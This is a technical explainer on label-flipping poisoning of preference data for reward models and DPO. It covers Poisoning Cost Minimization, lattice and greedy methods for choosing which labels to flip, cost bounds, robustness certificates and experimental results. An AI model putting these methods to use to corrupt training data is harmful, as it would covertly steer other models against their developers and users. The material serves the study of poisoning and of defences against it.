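minimise Σ (ζ⁺_i + ζ⁻_i)

subject to Φ(ζ⁺ − ζ⁻) = Φ(θ_A − θ_O),

0 ≤ ζ⁺ ≤ 1 − θ_O and 0 ≤ ζ⁻ ≤ θ_O.

In the example, the first four labels can only fall and the fifth can only rise. The decreases must lower Φθ by 3, plus whatever any increase in the fifth label adds. Lowering only the fourth label by 1 achieves this. Any other valid solution changes at least one label that has a third of the fourth label's effect, so its absolute changes sum to more than 1.

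### Poisoning Cost Minimization

The solution may require a label probability of, say, 0.4, which a single annotator's vote can't express. Kusaka and colleagues therefore add a rounding step. Their method, Poisoning Cost Minimization (PCM), works as follows:

1. Take the target labels θ_A from an existing attack, or specify them by hand.
2. Compute the feature differences Φ from the reward model. If its features will change during training, use their initial values.
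3. Solve the convex problem to find the cheapest change ζ.
4. Round each entry of θ_O + ζ to the nearest multiple of 1/m, where m is the number of annotators per comparison.
5. Set the m labels for each comparison to match the rounded share.

If the features are fixed, only the rounding can change the learned reward. It has no effect in the five-comparison example, because the solution with the smallest total change already consists of whole labels. But suppose the original attack had flipped only the first two labels, lowering Φθ from 6 to 4 and the weight to 0.16. The linear program would instead lower the fourth label by two thirds, to 1/3, for a total change of 0.67 rather than 2. With one annotator per comparison, PCM would round 1/3 down to 0. This would lower Φθ to 3 and change the weight to −0.16, so the learned reward would decrease with the feature when the attacker wanted it to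 increase slightly.

With three annotators per comparison, a label probability of 1/3 is one vote out of three, so the attacker would change two votes on the fourth comparison. The original attack would change six votes, three on each of the first two comparisons. With one annotator, no single flip gives a Φθ of 4, so the original two flips are the minimum. Finding the exact smallest set of whole labels to flip is a separate and generally harder problem, which Yang and colleagues study for DPO.

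Rounding usually affects only some of the labels. If the clean labels are all 0 or 1, the theory of linear programs implies that some optimal solution has at most as many labels strictly between 0 and 1 as there are features. In the example with one feature, at most one label is strictly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, at least 99% of the labels in such a solution need no rounding.

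### A lower limit on the cost

Kusaka and colleagues' second theorem gives a cost that no attack with the same target reward can go below. Let d = θ_A − θ_O be the original attack's changes. These can be split into two parts at right angles to each other, one that determines Φd and one that has no effect on it. The first part is

p = Φ†Φd,

where Φ† is the pseudo-inverse of Φ, a substitute for the ordinary inverse that exists for any matrix. Under ℓ1, the lower limit is

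Σ p_i² / max |p_i|.

Kusaka and colleagues derive this limit from the dual of the convex problem, a related maximisation whose best value equals the smallest total change that succeeds. A shorter argument also works. Any successful change ζ has the same effective part p, so Σ p_i ζ_i must equal Σ p_i². But Σ p_i ζ_i can't exceed the largest |p_i| times the total change Σ|ζ_i|, so the total change must be at least Σ p_i² divided by the largest |p_i|.

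In the example, d is (−1, −1, −1, 0, 0) and Φd is −3. The squares of the feature differences add up to 13, so

p = −(3/13) · (1, 1, 1, 3, 1).

The sum of the squares of p is (9/169) × 13 = 9/13, and its largest entry in absolute value is also 9/13, so the lower limit is exactly 1. Flipping the fourth label meets this limit, so no attack can reach this reward with less total change, even if it changes probabilities by fractions.

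With a single feature, the limit is the required shift in Φθ divided by the largest shift that one flip can cause, here 3/3. This limit can be too low because the attacker can use the most effective flip only once. If the original attack had flipped the first, second and fourth labels, the shift would be 5 and the limit would be 5/3, or about 1.67. But after the fourth label is flipped to 0, the remaining shift of 2 must come from comparisons with feature differences of 1, which takes two more flips. The true minimum is therefore 3, so that attack has no unnecessary flips.

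The limit also applies only to attacks that reach the target reward exactly. To make the weight in the example negative, an attacker only needs to lower Φθ below 3.5, which takes a total change in probability slightly above 0.83. A single annotator's vote still has to change by 1, however.

A developer can also use the lower limit to see what a given amount of corruption might achieve. Kusaka and colleagues advise anyone who lets an untrusted annotator label k comparisons to prepare for every target whose lower limit is at most k. In the example, the labels (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) differ from the clean ones in three places, so someone who only counted the differences might conclude that one corrupted label couldn't produce the resulting reward. The lower limit is 1, which correctly leaves that possibility open. However, the limit can also leave open targets that k corrupted labels can't produce.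 For k = 1, it allows any Φθ from 3 to 9, but no labels can raise Φθ above 7.

### An upper limit that sometimes says nothing

The third theorem gives an amount of label change that is always enough for the attack to succeed. Of all the changes that produce the right Φθ, p is the smallest under ℓ2, but it may push labels outside the permitted range. In the example, it would lower the fifth label from 0 to −0.23.

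Kusaka and colleagues fix this by mixing p with the original attack d. Any weighted average of the two still gives the right Φθ, and enough of d brings every label back into range. Let α* be the furthest that any label in θ_O + p falls outside the range from 0 to 1, and let ᾱ be the smallest distance between any target label in θ_A and the nearer end of that range. The mixture

(α* · d + ᾱ · p) / (α* + ᾱ)

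is then a valid attack, and the upper limit is the cost of this mixture or of d, whichever is lower.

If any target label is 0 or 1, ᾱ is zero. This is always the case when each comparison has one annotator. If p also goes out of range anywhere, the mixture consists entirely of d, and the upper limit is the size of the original attack. In the example, the theorem guarantees only that 3 flips are enough, although 1 is. PCM may still reduce the label changes in these cases, but this formula doesn't guarantee it.

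Replacing the target labels with the probabilities that the target reward predicts can often give a better limit. These probabilities have the same Φθ as the target labels, so they define the same problem, and they are always strictly between 0 and 1. In the example, they are about 0.46 for the comparisons with a feature difference of 1 and 0.39 for the fourth. With these values, the theorem gives an upper limit of 1.73.

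| Quantity in the example | Total change |
|---|---|
| Original attack | 3 |
| Upper limit, from target labels of 0 and 1 | 3 |
| Upper limit, from the target reward's predictions | 1.73 |
| p alone, which goes out of range | 1.62 |
| Cheapest attack | 1 |
| Lower limit | 1 |

### Why more comparisons leave more room

The condition on Φζ gives one equation per feature, and the attacker chooses one label change per comparison. With N comparisons and n features, there are therefore at least N − n independent ways to alter the labels without changing Φθ. For a reward model with 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, there are at least 95,904. The attacker can add any combination of these alterations to the original attack, as long as every label stays in range. PCM finds the combination that cancels as much of the original change as possible.

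In the five-comparison example, one such alteration restores the first three labels and flips the fourth. These changes add +3 and −3 to Φθ, so they cancel. If there are no more comparisons than features and no feature difference is a combination of the others, no such alteration exists, and only the original attack's exact label changes can reproduce its Φθ.

More comparisons don't guarantee fewer label changes, because some of these alterations may require raising labels that are already 1 or lowering labels that are already 0. The original attack may also have already used the most effective flips, as it did when it flipped the first, second and fourth labels.

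### Richer features

Adding features adds equations, which can rule out alternatives that need fewer label changes. Kusaka and colleagues' Proposition 4 compares two sets of features, where the second can express every pattern of score differences across the dataset that the first can. If both can represent the target reward, the minimum number of label changes is at least as high with the second set as with the first.

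Suppose the five-comparison model gains a second feature, and the two options differ in that feature only in the fourth comparison, by 1. The target reward still has a weight of −0.16 on the first feature, and its weight on the second is 0. The second feature requires the fourth label's probability to equal the target reward's prediction, about 0.385. The attacker can therefore lower that label by only 0.615, and must lower the first three labels by a total of about 1.156 to bring the first feature's weight to the target. The minimum total change rises from 1 to about 1.77.

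Kusaka and colleagues take the proposition to suggest that models with more features are more robust to label flipping. It does not prove this for every pair of language models, because the larger model's features may not express everything that the smaller model's can. A feature that duplicates existing ones adds no condition, so the minimum number of flips stays the same. The proposition also holds the target reward fixed. A richer model can represent rewards that a simpler one can't, and some of those might serve the attacker just as well with fewer flips.

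### Tests on artificial data

To see how much PCM reduces the number of label changes in larger problems, Kusaka and colleagues generated datasets with 1,000 or 3,000 fixed features and roughly 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons. They drew the features of every response at random from a normal distribution and set every clean label to favour the first response. They varied the number of annotators per comparison from 1 to 10, and ran five trials with newly generated data.

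PCM reduced the number of label flips in two attacks that each originally flipped about 10% of the labels. One flipped labels at random. The other was a version of RankPoison that tried to raise the scores of responses with a high value of the first feature, rather than the scores of longer responses.

Fewer label changes were needed once there were about five times as many comparisons as features, and the reduction grew with the dataset. The smallest total label change, before rounding, always lay between the theoretical lower limit and the total size of p, which was three to four times that limit. For the reason given above, the size of p is not a guaranteed upper limit in these tests, but in practice it worked as one whenever it was below the original total label change.

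A rough calculation for random flips gives similar figures. If an attacker flips a share b of N labels, the squared length of the change d is bN. Projecting d onto n random directions out of N keeps about n/N of its squared length, so the squared length of p is about bn. If the entries of p follow a normal distribution, their absolute values add up to about 0.8 · √(bnN). With b at 10%, this total falls below the original bN flips once N exceeds about 6.4n, close to the 5n observed. For 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, the total is about 2,500, compared with 10,000 flips in the original attack. By the same calculation, the ratio between p and the lower limit is about 3.5.

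Kusaka and colleagues say the reduction in flips compared with random flipping grows linearly with N. But they plot their results on logarithmic axes, where growth by any power of N can appear as a straight line. The rough calculation suggests that the necessary flip rate falls with the square root of N, so ten times as much data would cut that rate to about a third, though the number of flips would still rise.

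To check the effect of rounding, the researchers trained one reward model on the clean labels, one on the original attack's labels and one on PCM's rounded labels. They then calculated a performance loss rate, which is the total difference in predicted preference probabilities between PCM's model and the original attack's model, divided by the total difference between the original attack's model and the clean model. The rate is 0 if PCM reproduces the original attack exactly, and about 0.42 in the earlier case where rounding changed the learned weight from 0.16 to −0.16.

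More annotators per comparison reduced the loss rate but hardly affected the cost. Even with one annotator, the loss rate was only about 0.1 in sufficiently large datasets. This fits the earlier result that the number of features can limit how many labels need rounding, so those labels make up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

The reduction in flips grew more slowly for the version of RankPoison than for random flips. This is probably because random flips push the learned weights in many directions and largely cancel out, so a much smaller set of flips can reproduce their net effect. RankPoison's flips all push in much the same direction, so their effects add up. The random attack therefore makes PCM look more effective than it would be against carefully chosen flips.

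The artificial labels also contain no real preferences, because the features are random and the first response always wins. Even the clean reward model therefore learns only noise. Real annotators' labels follow patterns in the features, and the feature differences in real text are spread very unevenly, so the threshold of five comparisons per feature may differ for real preference data.

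## Finding the smallest set of whole labels

On a small dataset, PCM's rounding step can leave the learned weight far from the attacker's target. In the five-comparison example, when the original attack flips the first two labels, the smallest fractional attack lowers the fourth label by 2/3. Rounding this to a full flip gives a learned weight of −0.16 instead of 0.16, and rounding it to no flip leaves the weight at its clean value of 1.21.

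The attacker must flip at least two whole labels to reach the target, as many as in the original attack. If labels could be changed fractionally, the minimum would be 0.67 flips, two thirds fewer. Four pairs of flips lower Φθ by exactly the required 2. Three of them combine any two of the first three labels, each of which lowers Φθ by 1. The other pair is the fourth label, which lowers it by 3, and the fifth, which raises it by 1.

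### Rounding in larger datasets

Rounding does less harm when there are many comparisons per feature. Suppose the dataset contains ten copies of each comparison, and the original attack flips all twenty copies of the first two comparisons.

| | Five comparisons | Ten copies of each |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 2 flips | 20 flips |
| Cheapest fractional attack | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| After rounding | 1 flip | 7 flips |
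| Learned weight after rounding (target 0.16) | −0.16 | 0.12 |
| Fewest whole flips that reach the target exactly | 2 | 8 |

The fractional attack now fully flips the labels on six copies of the fourth comparison and changes the label on a seventh copy by 2/3. After rounding, Φθ falls by 21 instead of 20, and the weight has the right sign. If at most one label per feature is fractional, rounding changes Φθ by at most half the longest feature difference times the number of features, however large the dataset is. The change in Φθ that the attacker needs usually grows with the dataset, so the rounding error becomes smaller relative to that change.

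However, the linear program can have several solutions with the same total change. Lowering all ten copies of the fourth label by 2/3 also gives a total change of 6.67, but rounding then flips all ten, and the weight is −0.16 again. Rounding is therefore safest when the solver returns a solution with few fractional labels.

### A flip moves the gradient by a fixed amount

Yang and colleagues search for whole flips from the start. Their learner is DPO with a log-linear policy, which gives each response a probability proportional to e^(u·ψ), where u is a list of learned weights and ψ is the response's feature vector, of length at most 1. The reference policy has the same form, with weights u_ref. Comparison i then contributes the loss

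−log σ(t), with t = w_i · τ · v_i·(u − u_ref).

As before, v_i is the feature difference, w_i is the label (+1 or −1) and τ, which Yang and colleagues write as β, sets the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

By the same argument as for a reward model with fixed features, a flip always shifts the gradient, which lists the slope of the loss in each weight, by the vector

w_i τ v_i.

Flipping the label changes the gradient from −0.12 to 0.88 times this vector if the policy strongly agrees with the label (t = 2), and from −0.5 to 0.5 times it if the policy is undecided (t = 0). The shift is the same in both cases, so the attacker can calculate it before training begins.

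Yang and colleagues also add a penalty, (λ/2)‖u − u_ref‖², to the total loss. This gives the loss exactly one minimum, even if some weights agree with every label. Training therefore ends at the target weights u† if and only if the gradient there is zero.

Let g† be the gradient of the clean loss at u†, and let V be the matrix whose columns are the shifts from each possible flip. Let x, which stood for a prompt earlier, now be a list with a 1 for every flipped label and a 0 for every other label. The gradient at the target after the attack is g† + Vx, so the attacker's problem is to

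minimise Σ x_i subject to Vx = −g†, with every x_i equal to 0 or 1.

This is a binary sparse approximation problem, where the goal is to produce a given vector by adding as few columns as possible from a fixed collection, using each column at most once. In the five-comparison example, with τ = 1, u_ref = 0 and no penalty, the columns are 1, 1, 1, 3 and −1, and the chosen columns must add up to 2. The smallest solutions are the same four pairs as before, three of the form 1 + 1 and one of the form 3 − 1.

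### The same condition with whole flips

Flipping label i changes its probability θ_i by −w_i, so Vx = −τΦζ, where ζ lists the label changes. If the target comes from an existing attack, Vx = −g† is the same as Kusaka and colleagues' condition, Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O). Yang and colleagues add only the requirement that every label changes completely or not at all.

Any set of whole flips that meets the condition is also a valid solution of the linear program, so the program's minimum, rounded up, is a lower limit on the number of flips needed. This limit is 1 for the five comparisons and 7 for the copied dataset, while the true minimums are 2 and 8.

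A target that comes from an existing attack always has at least one solution. If the attacker simply names a target policy, there may be none. A weight of exactly 0 in the example would require shifts that add up to 2.5, but flips can only produce whole numbers. Yang and colleagues therefore also accept a gradient error of up to ε:

‖Vx + g†‖ ≤ ε.

When ε is 0.5, flipping the fourth label alone is enough, because it produces a shift of 3, which is within 0.5 of the target. How much the remaining error changes the trained policy depends on the curvature of the loss.

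In RLHF, the fixed shift applies only to the reward model, and the final policy also depends on the second stage of training. For a neural network that learns its features, the shift changes during training. An attacker can still calculate the shifts at the target and make the gradient there zero, but this doesn't guarantee training will end there.

### Why the exact minimum is hard to find

Yang and colleagues point out that deciding whether any set of flips reaches a target is NP-hard. No known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of labels.

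The problem is hard even with a single feature, where each flip contributes one number and the attacker needs some of these numbers to add up to a given total. This is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Suppose the available shifts are 12, 17, 23, 31 and 38. The attacker can reach 71 (17 + 23 + 31) and 73 (12 + 23 + 38), but no combination gives 72. The attacker can't tell this from the sizes of the numbers and has to work through the combinations. The number of possible sets of flips grows from 32 with five labels to about 1.1 × 10^15 with 50. The fractional problem is much easier because the attacker can close any small gap by changing part of one label.

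NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and some datasets are easy. If the shifts are small whole numbers, one can list the reachable totals instead of the sets. The 32 sets of flips in the five-comparison example give only eight different totals, from −1 to 6. This shortcut fails when there are hundreds of features with arbitrary decimal values, because nearly every set has its own total.

An attacker who can flip a few more labels than the minimum doesn't need to find the smallest set, so the difficulty of finding it doesn't protect a developer.

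### Searching a grid of whole-number combinations

The first of Yang and colleagues' two methods, the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack, uses the mathematics of lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here all sums of whole-number multiples of the columns of V. Researchers have long had methods for finding a grid point close to a given target, so a natural idea is to find the grid point closest to −g†.

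Whole-number multiples include 2 and −1, but an attacker can flip each label only once. In the five-comparison example, using the first column twice also gives a total of 2, but reducing that multiple to 1 leaves a total of only 1, which misses the target. Looking for the closest point also ignores how many flips the attacker uses.

Yang and colleagues address both problems with a penalty M. For any list z of whole numbers, they measure

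‖Vz + g†‖² + M² Σ z_i².

When every entry is 0 or 1, the last sum is the number of flips. Using two different flips adds 2M² to the score, while using the same flip twice adds 4M².

The attacker searches for the lowest score in two stages. First, the LLL algorithm describes the same grid with shorter and more nearly perpendicular steps. Then Babai's nearest-plane algorithm rounds the target to a nearby grid point, one coordinate at a time. Finally, the attacker sets any entry below 0 to 0 and any entry above 1 to 1.

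The right value of M is a compromise. Yang and colleagues prove that if M is large enough, every entry in the best list is −1, 0 or 1, and that ruling out negative entries leaves only 0 and 1. But if M is too large, saving a flip matters more than hitting the target, and the best list may contain too few flips or none at all. A second theorem says that minimising the score over lists of 0s and 1s gives the smallest exact attack if

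ρ_k² > M²(K* − k) for every k below K*.

Here K* is the smallest number of flips that reaches the target, and ρ_k is the smallest error possible with exactly k flips. In the example, K* is 2. With no flips the error is 2, and with one flip it is at least 1, so M has to be below 1.

The first theorem's threshold for the same example is 3.65, so no M satisfies both theorems. The same is true of every exact attack. Let B be the length of the longest shift. Leaving out one flip from the smallest attack causes an error of at most B, so the second theorem requires M to be below B, but the first theorem's threshold is never below B. Yang and colleagues say the first threshold is conservative, and their method often works well below it, but without the first theorem's guarantee.

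The second theorem also concerns the list with the lowest score, which the search may not find. In the worst case, LLL and Babai's algorithm can find a point whose distance from the target exceeds the smallest possible distance by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of labels. For 50 labels and the usual settings, the guarantee allows a factor of about 240 million. Typical results are far better, but the computation also grows quickly with the number of labels, so Yang and colleagues ran the method only on subsets of 20 and 50 comparisons.

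### Choosing one flip at a time

The second method, the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack, is greedy. It makes the choice that looks best at each step and never reverses it. It tracks the remainder, the part of −g† that the chosen flips have not yet supplied.

1. Start with the whole of −g† as the remainder.
2. Among the unflipped labels, choose the one whose shift lines up best with the remainder, judged by direction and not by length.
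3. Flip that label and subtract its shift from the remainder.
4. Repeat until the remainder is no longer than ε or the attacker has used up a budget of K flips.

The greedy method can go wrong when shifts resemble one another. Suppose there are two features and three available shifts, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), and the attacker needs (1, 1). The first two shifts add up to exactly that. But the greedy method picks (0.6, 0.6) first because it points in the same direction as the target. That leaves (0.4, 0.4), and neither of the other shifts nor their sum equals it.

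Yang and colleagues give a condition that rules out such mistakes. Define the coherence μ of the dataset as the largest absolute cosine of the angle between any two shifts. It is 0 if all the shifts are perpendicular and 1 if any two lie along the same line. Let b be the length of the shortest shift. If some set of K* flips reaches the target exactly and

μ < b / ((2K* − 1)B),

the greedy method picks a correct flip every time and finishes after K* steps. If the flips reach the target only approximately, the allowed error ε must also be less than half of b − (2K* − 1)μB.

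The proof for exact attacks compares the scores of correct and incorrect flips when k correct flips remain. Each remaining correct flip scores at least b − (k − 1)μB, its own length minus the most that the others can cancel. An incorrect flip gets its score only from its resemblance to the remaining correct ones, so it scores at most kμB. The condition keeps the lower bound for correct flips above the upper bound for incorrect ones for every k up to K*. In the example with three shifts, μ is 0.71, but a guarantee for two flips requires μ below 0.28.

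This condition is strict. If all shifts have the same length, it requires a coherence below 0.2 for three flips and below 0.053 for ten. A standard result called the Welch bound also prevents coherence from being very low when comparisons greatly outnumber features. With 384 features and 160,000 comparisons, coherence is at least 0.051, so the guarantee can never cover more than ten flips. Similar feature differences also give an attacker more ways to replace one flip with another, so datasets that offer many alternative attacks tend to fail the condition.

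### Proving that a number of flips is too few

Yang and colleagues also derive lower limits on the number of flips that hold for any search method.

The simplest uses only length. Every response's feature vector has length at most 1, so a feature difference has length at most 2 and a flip shifts the gradient by at most 2τ. An exact attack therefore needs at least

‖g†‖ / (2τ)

flips, or ‖g†‖/(2β) in Yang and colleagues' notation. If the attacker accepts an error of ε, the limit is (‖g†‖ − ε)/(2τ). Yang and colleagues note that a smaller τ weakens each flip, so that cancelling a fixed g† may take more of them. However, g† itself depends on τ, so lowering τ doesn't necessarily make a given target policy harder to reach.

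The other two results are robustness certificates. No attack with K flips or fewer can succeed if either of these inequalities holds:

‖g†‖ − ε > √K · ‖V‖

(‖g†‖ − ε)² > B² (K + μK(K − 1)).

In the first bound, ‖V‖ is the spectral norm of V, the largest factor by which multiplying by V can lengthen a vector. A vector with K ones and zeros elsewhere has length √K, so K flips can shift the gradient by at most √K · ‖V‖. The second bound comes from squaring the length of the total shift, which gives K terms of at most B², one for each flip, and K(K − 1) terms of at most μB², which measure how much the flips reinforce each other.

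Suppose every shift has length 1, g† has length 10 and the attacker allows no error. The simple length argument gives a minimum of 10 flips. If μ is 0.1, the second certificate raises the minimum to 28. If all the shifts are perpendicular, the minimum is 100, because shifts in different directions add up to a shorter total than shifts in the same direction.

But coherence depends on the two most similar shifts in the dataset. A single duplicated comparison makes μ equal to 1, and the second certificate then gives a minimum of 10 flips, the same as the simple length argument. The spectral norm depends on all the shifts together, so one duplicate hardly affects it.

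In the five-comparison example, ‖g†‖ is 2, B is 3 and ‖V‖ is about 3.6, so neither certificate rules out a one-flip attack. No such attack exists, but it fails because the available numbers don't match, and the certificates use only lengths and directions. Each certificate also covers just one target policy, so proving that 100 flips can't produce a particular harmful policy doesn't rule out their producing a slightly different one that is equally harmful.

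### Tests with planted attacks

Yang and colleagues tested both methods on planted attacks. They chose some labels at random, added up the shifts from flipping them, and used the total as −g†. They then checked how many of the chosen labels each method recovered. Planting an attack guarantees that a solution exists, but an attacker who starts from a target policy has no such guarantee.

On artificial data with 64 features, 20 comparisons and five planted flips, the lattice method recovered nearly all the flips when M was small. Recovery fell quickly once M passed about 0.68, the limit from the second theorem. Calculating that limit required checking every set of four or fewer flips, about 6,200 in all. That check already shows that no smaller attack exists, so the theorem explains the results but is of little use for choosing M in practice.

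The test of the greedy method used an artificial dataset with 200 features, 200 comparisons and a coherence of 0.197. The guarantee covers up to three flips, and the method recovered every planted flip in 200 trials for each number of flips in that range. In tests with up to 60 planted flips, recovery stayed high beyond three and declined only gradually, so the method can work well without the guarantee.

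The researchers also used Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of preferences from Reddit, with 768 features per response. In a comparison on 50 preference pairs with seven planted flips, the lattice and greedy methods both found all seven and chose no other labels. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method about 0.00014.

They also tested the greedy method on two subsets of 401 pairs, with ten planted flips and a budget of 15. One subset was random and had a coherence of 0.807. For the other, they chose pairs with less similar shifts, which reduced the coherence to 0.263. The greedy method recovered more of the planted flips in this second subset, and the remainder often came close to zero after about ten flips. In the random subset, it made more wrong choices, and later flips sometimes increased the remainder.

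These problems were easy because none had more comparisons than features. Unless some shifts are linear combinations of others, only one list x then satisfies Vx = −g†, and ordinary linear algebra can find it without searching through sets of flips. The planted attack is then the only exact attack, and therefore the smallest. The tests show that the methods can recover a planted attack, but not how well either method finds a smaller one in a large dataset, where many sets of labels can lead to the same policy.

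Retraining adds only limited evidence. In the 50-pair comparison, the policy trained on the attacked labels was at an ℓ1 distance of 0.224 from the clean policy. In the tests on Stanford Human Preferences, the distance between policies trained on the recovered flips and on the planted flips was only about 0.012. But that distance barely changed even when M was so large that the lattice method missed most of the planted flips, so it's a poor test of whether a method found the right labels.

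In their later work on defences, Yang and colleagues ran the greedy method without planting a solution. They used 160,000 pairs from the same dataset, this time with 384 features, and allowed 48,000 flips, or 30% of the labels. The target weights were as far from the reference policy as the clean weights, but in the opposite direction. The greedy method used all 48,000 flips and left a remainder 9.4% as long as g†. Ordinary DPO trained on these labels produced weights 30.7 from the clean weights, while the target was 40.3 from them. The attack changed the policy substantially but did not reach its target, and the experiment does not show whether a better choice of 48,000 flips, or of far fewer, would have reached it.

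## When the cheaper attack keeps its effect

The greedy attack on 160,000 comparisons stopped short of its target, and PCM usually misses its target slightly because of rounding. How much a miss matters depends on how label changes affect the trained policy.

### From labels to policy

Kusaka and colleagues prove that a set of labels with fewer corruptions leads to the same policy as the original attack, but the proof has four linked steps, each with its own assumptions.

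| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Both sets of labels have the same total, Φθ | The attacker knows the feature differences, training doesn't change them, and label probabilities can take any value |
| The loss has a single lowest point | A finite optimum exists, and the comparisons cover every way in which two responses can differ |
| Both sets of labels lead to the same reward | Training reaches the lowest point |
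| The same reward leads to the same policy | The learner uses the same reference policy and τ, and finds the best policy for its reward |

The first step fails if the attacker has the wrong features. In the five-comparison example, flipping the fourth label can replace three other flips because its feature difference is 3. If the difference in the learner's model is actually 2, the original attack produces a weight of −0.53, but the replacement produces a weight of 0, which leaves the learner indifferent.

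The second step relies on the loss curving upwards in every direction that changes a prediction, which it does because predicted probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1. Two rewards that both minimise the loss must therefore make the same predictions on the training data. The coverage assumption extends this agreement to all other responses. It rules out datasets in which, for example, every comparison pairs two equally polite answers, so that any weight on politeness fits equally well.

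Training must also reach the lowest point of the loss. Developers usually update a model on small batches, and two sets of labels with the same overall total can have different totals within a batch. If the first batch in the example contains the first three comparisons, the original attack's labels push the weight down and the cheaper attack's labels push it up. This difference disappears if training continues to the lowest point, but may remain if training stops early.

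RLHF's last step turns the reward into a policy, and Yang and colleagues note that the result can depend on the reinforcement learning algorithm, the KL penalty and the type of policy model. A small τ also magnifies errors in the reward. In the example with ten copies of each comparison, rounding changed the learned weight from 0.16 to 0.12. If τ is 0.1 and two responses that start equally likely differ by 1 in the feature, this change lowers the favoured response's final probability from 83% to 78%.

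### How far off the policy can be

Yang and colleagues give a limit on the error when the labels only nearly match. Let ε now be the most that the length of the gradient at the target weights u† can be, and let û be the weights that training finds. Suppose the loss is m-strongly convex, which means that the gradients at any two points differ by at least m times the distance between the points. (Earlier, m was the number of annotators.) The gradient is zero at û and no longer than ε at u†, so

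‖û − u†‖ ≤ ε/m.

For PCM with fixed features, the leftover gradient is the rounding error in Φθ, multiplied by τ if the learner uses DPO.

The DPO loss flattens out where the policy strongly agrees or disagrees with the labels, so the data alone don't guarantee any minimum curvature m across all possible weights. The penalty (λ/2)‖u − u_ref‖² adds curvature of exactly λ everywhere. Without further information about the data, we can therefore only use m = λ, which makes the limit ε/λ. This is very large when λ is small.

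Suppose an attacker in the five-comparison example wants the result of flipping the first two labels but flips the fourth instead. With τ = 1 and u_ref = 0, the gradient at that target result then has length 1.

| Penalty λ | Actual error in the weight | Limit, ε/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.31 | 100 |

Weakening the penalty hardly changes the actual error, because the five comparisons also hold the weight in place. They contribute a curvature of at least 3.1 between the target and the learned weight, which would limit the error to about 0.32. But an analyst can use that limit only after establishing roughly where training will end. Ten copies of each comparison would make the curvature ten times as large, so the same leftover gradient would move the weight by only about 0.03, but the general limit would still be 1/λ.

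Yang and colleagues then use a lemma from Nika and colleagues to turn the limit on the weights into one on the policy. With n features, the ℓ1 distance between the trained policy and the target is at most η if

ε ≤ mη/(2√n).

Yang and colleagues' tests with 50 and 401 comparisons used 768 features. With that many features, a tolerance η of 0.1, and a λ of 0.01 that supplies all the guaranteed curvature, ε can be at most 0.000018. A single flip can shift the gradient by up to 0.2 when τ is 0.1, about 11,000 times as much, so a set of whole flips will rarely match the target closely enough for the guarantee to apply.

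The factor 2√n makes the limit on ε stricter than necessary. When the weights of a log-linear policy move slightly, each response's probability rises or falls according to how its score changes relative to the average change. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the typical size of these differences can't exceed the distance the weights move, so the ℓ1 distance between two policies is at most the distance between their weights. Dropping the factor raises the permitted ε to 0.001, which is still only 1/200 of the largest effect of one flip, mainly because the penalty is weak.

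A stronger penalty would tighten the guarantee, but it would also pull the learned policy towards the reference policy. Nika and colleagues studied attackers who add comparisons, and their results suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF does, especially when the target is far from it. Raising λ can therefore change how many flips are needed to reach a target, as well as how precisely an analyst can predict the outcome.

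### When training changes the features

The limit on the error doesn't carry over to a neural network that learns its own features, because its loss is generally not convex. Several different rewards may also fit the same labels equally well. Suppose the longer response in every comparison is also the more polite one. A network could fit the labels by learning a feature for either length or politeness, but the two resulting rewards would rank a short, polite answer and a long, rude one differently. Which reward the network learns depends on its initial weights and the training algorithm, so the attacker can't guarantee the desired reward through the labels alone.

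Kusaka and colleagues therefore use a weaker test of success for trained features. The target reward must be among those that fit best, but not every best-fitting reward has to lead to the target policy. Any attack that is certain to succeed also passes this test, so the minimum number of corrupted labels needed to pass it is a lower limit on the number needed to guarantee success.

Their Proposition 5 shows that, under the weaker test, the attacker needs no more label changes than PCM's convex problem requires when solved with the target reward's features. An attacker usually doesn't know these features before training, so PCM uses the initial ones.

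For a lower limit, Kusaka and colleagues consider the worst case for the developer. Each independent feature adds an equation that the attacker has to satisfy, so the attacker's ideal is a network with only one feature, the target reward itself. Let s_i be the lead that the target reward gives the first response in comparison i. The equations in Φζ = Φ(θ_A − θ_O) then reduce to one:

Σ s_i ζ_i = Σ s_i (θ_A,i − θ_O,i).

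Theorem 6 states that no attack can pass the weaker test at a lower cost than the cheapest ζ that satisfies this equation and keeps every label probability between 0 and 1. The reason is that any features able to represent the target reward have their own set of equations, and adding these up with the target reward's weights always gives this one. (The last line of the published proof states the inequality backwards, but the theorem follows from the steps before it.)

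A developer can calculate this limit from the labels and the target reward, without knowing which features the network will learn. Under ℓ1, the solution with the smallest total change alters the labels with the largest leads first, provided they can move in the required direction. Dividing the size of the required sum by the largest lead, as in the earlier formula for a single feature, gives a simpler but sometimes lower limit. Suppose an original attack flips 5,000 labels, each contributing 0.5 to the sum on average, and the largest lead in the dataset is 5 points. The sum is then 2,500, and the simpler limit is 500 flips.

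The worst case can lower the minimum considerably. In the earlier example, adding a second feature that differs only in the fourth comparison raised the minimum total change from 1 to about 1.77. The target reward gives the second feature no weight, so it doesn't affect the single equation, and the minimum is 1 again. Flipping the fourth label achieves this minimum.

### Why the limit doesn't help the attacker

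Flipping the fourth label in this example produces the target reward only if the network ignores the second feature. If the network can use both features, it can fit the altered labels better, lowering the loss from 3.43 to about 2.25. A large negative weight on the second feature accounts for the flipped label, and a weight of 1.10 on the first feature fits the other four, three of which favour the first response. The learner then favours responses with more of the first feature, although the attacker wanted the opposite.

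The example also shows a gap in Kusaka and colleagues' argument. Their equations make the target the best reward for one choice of features, but their weaker test requires it to be the best of all the rewards the network can learn. The lower limit still holds, because a reward that is best overall is also best for any fixed features that can represent it, and so satisfies the single equation. But the upper limit in Proposition 5 applies if the network settles on the target's features, not if its features keep adapting to the altered labels.

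Kusaka and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case may be too conservative for a defender. The network may be unable to learn the required features, training may not find an optimum, and there may be several optima. For any of these reasons, the smallest attack that works in theory may fail in practice.

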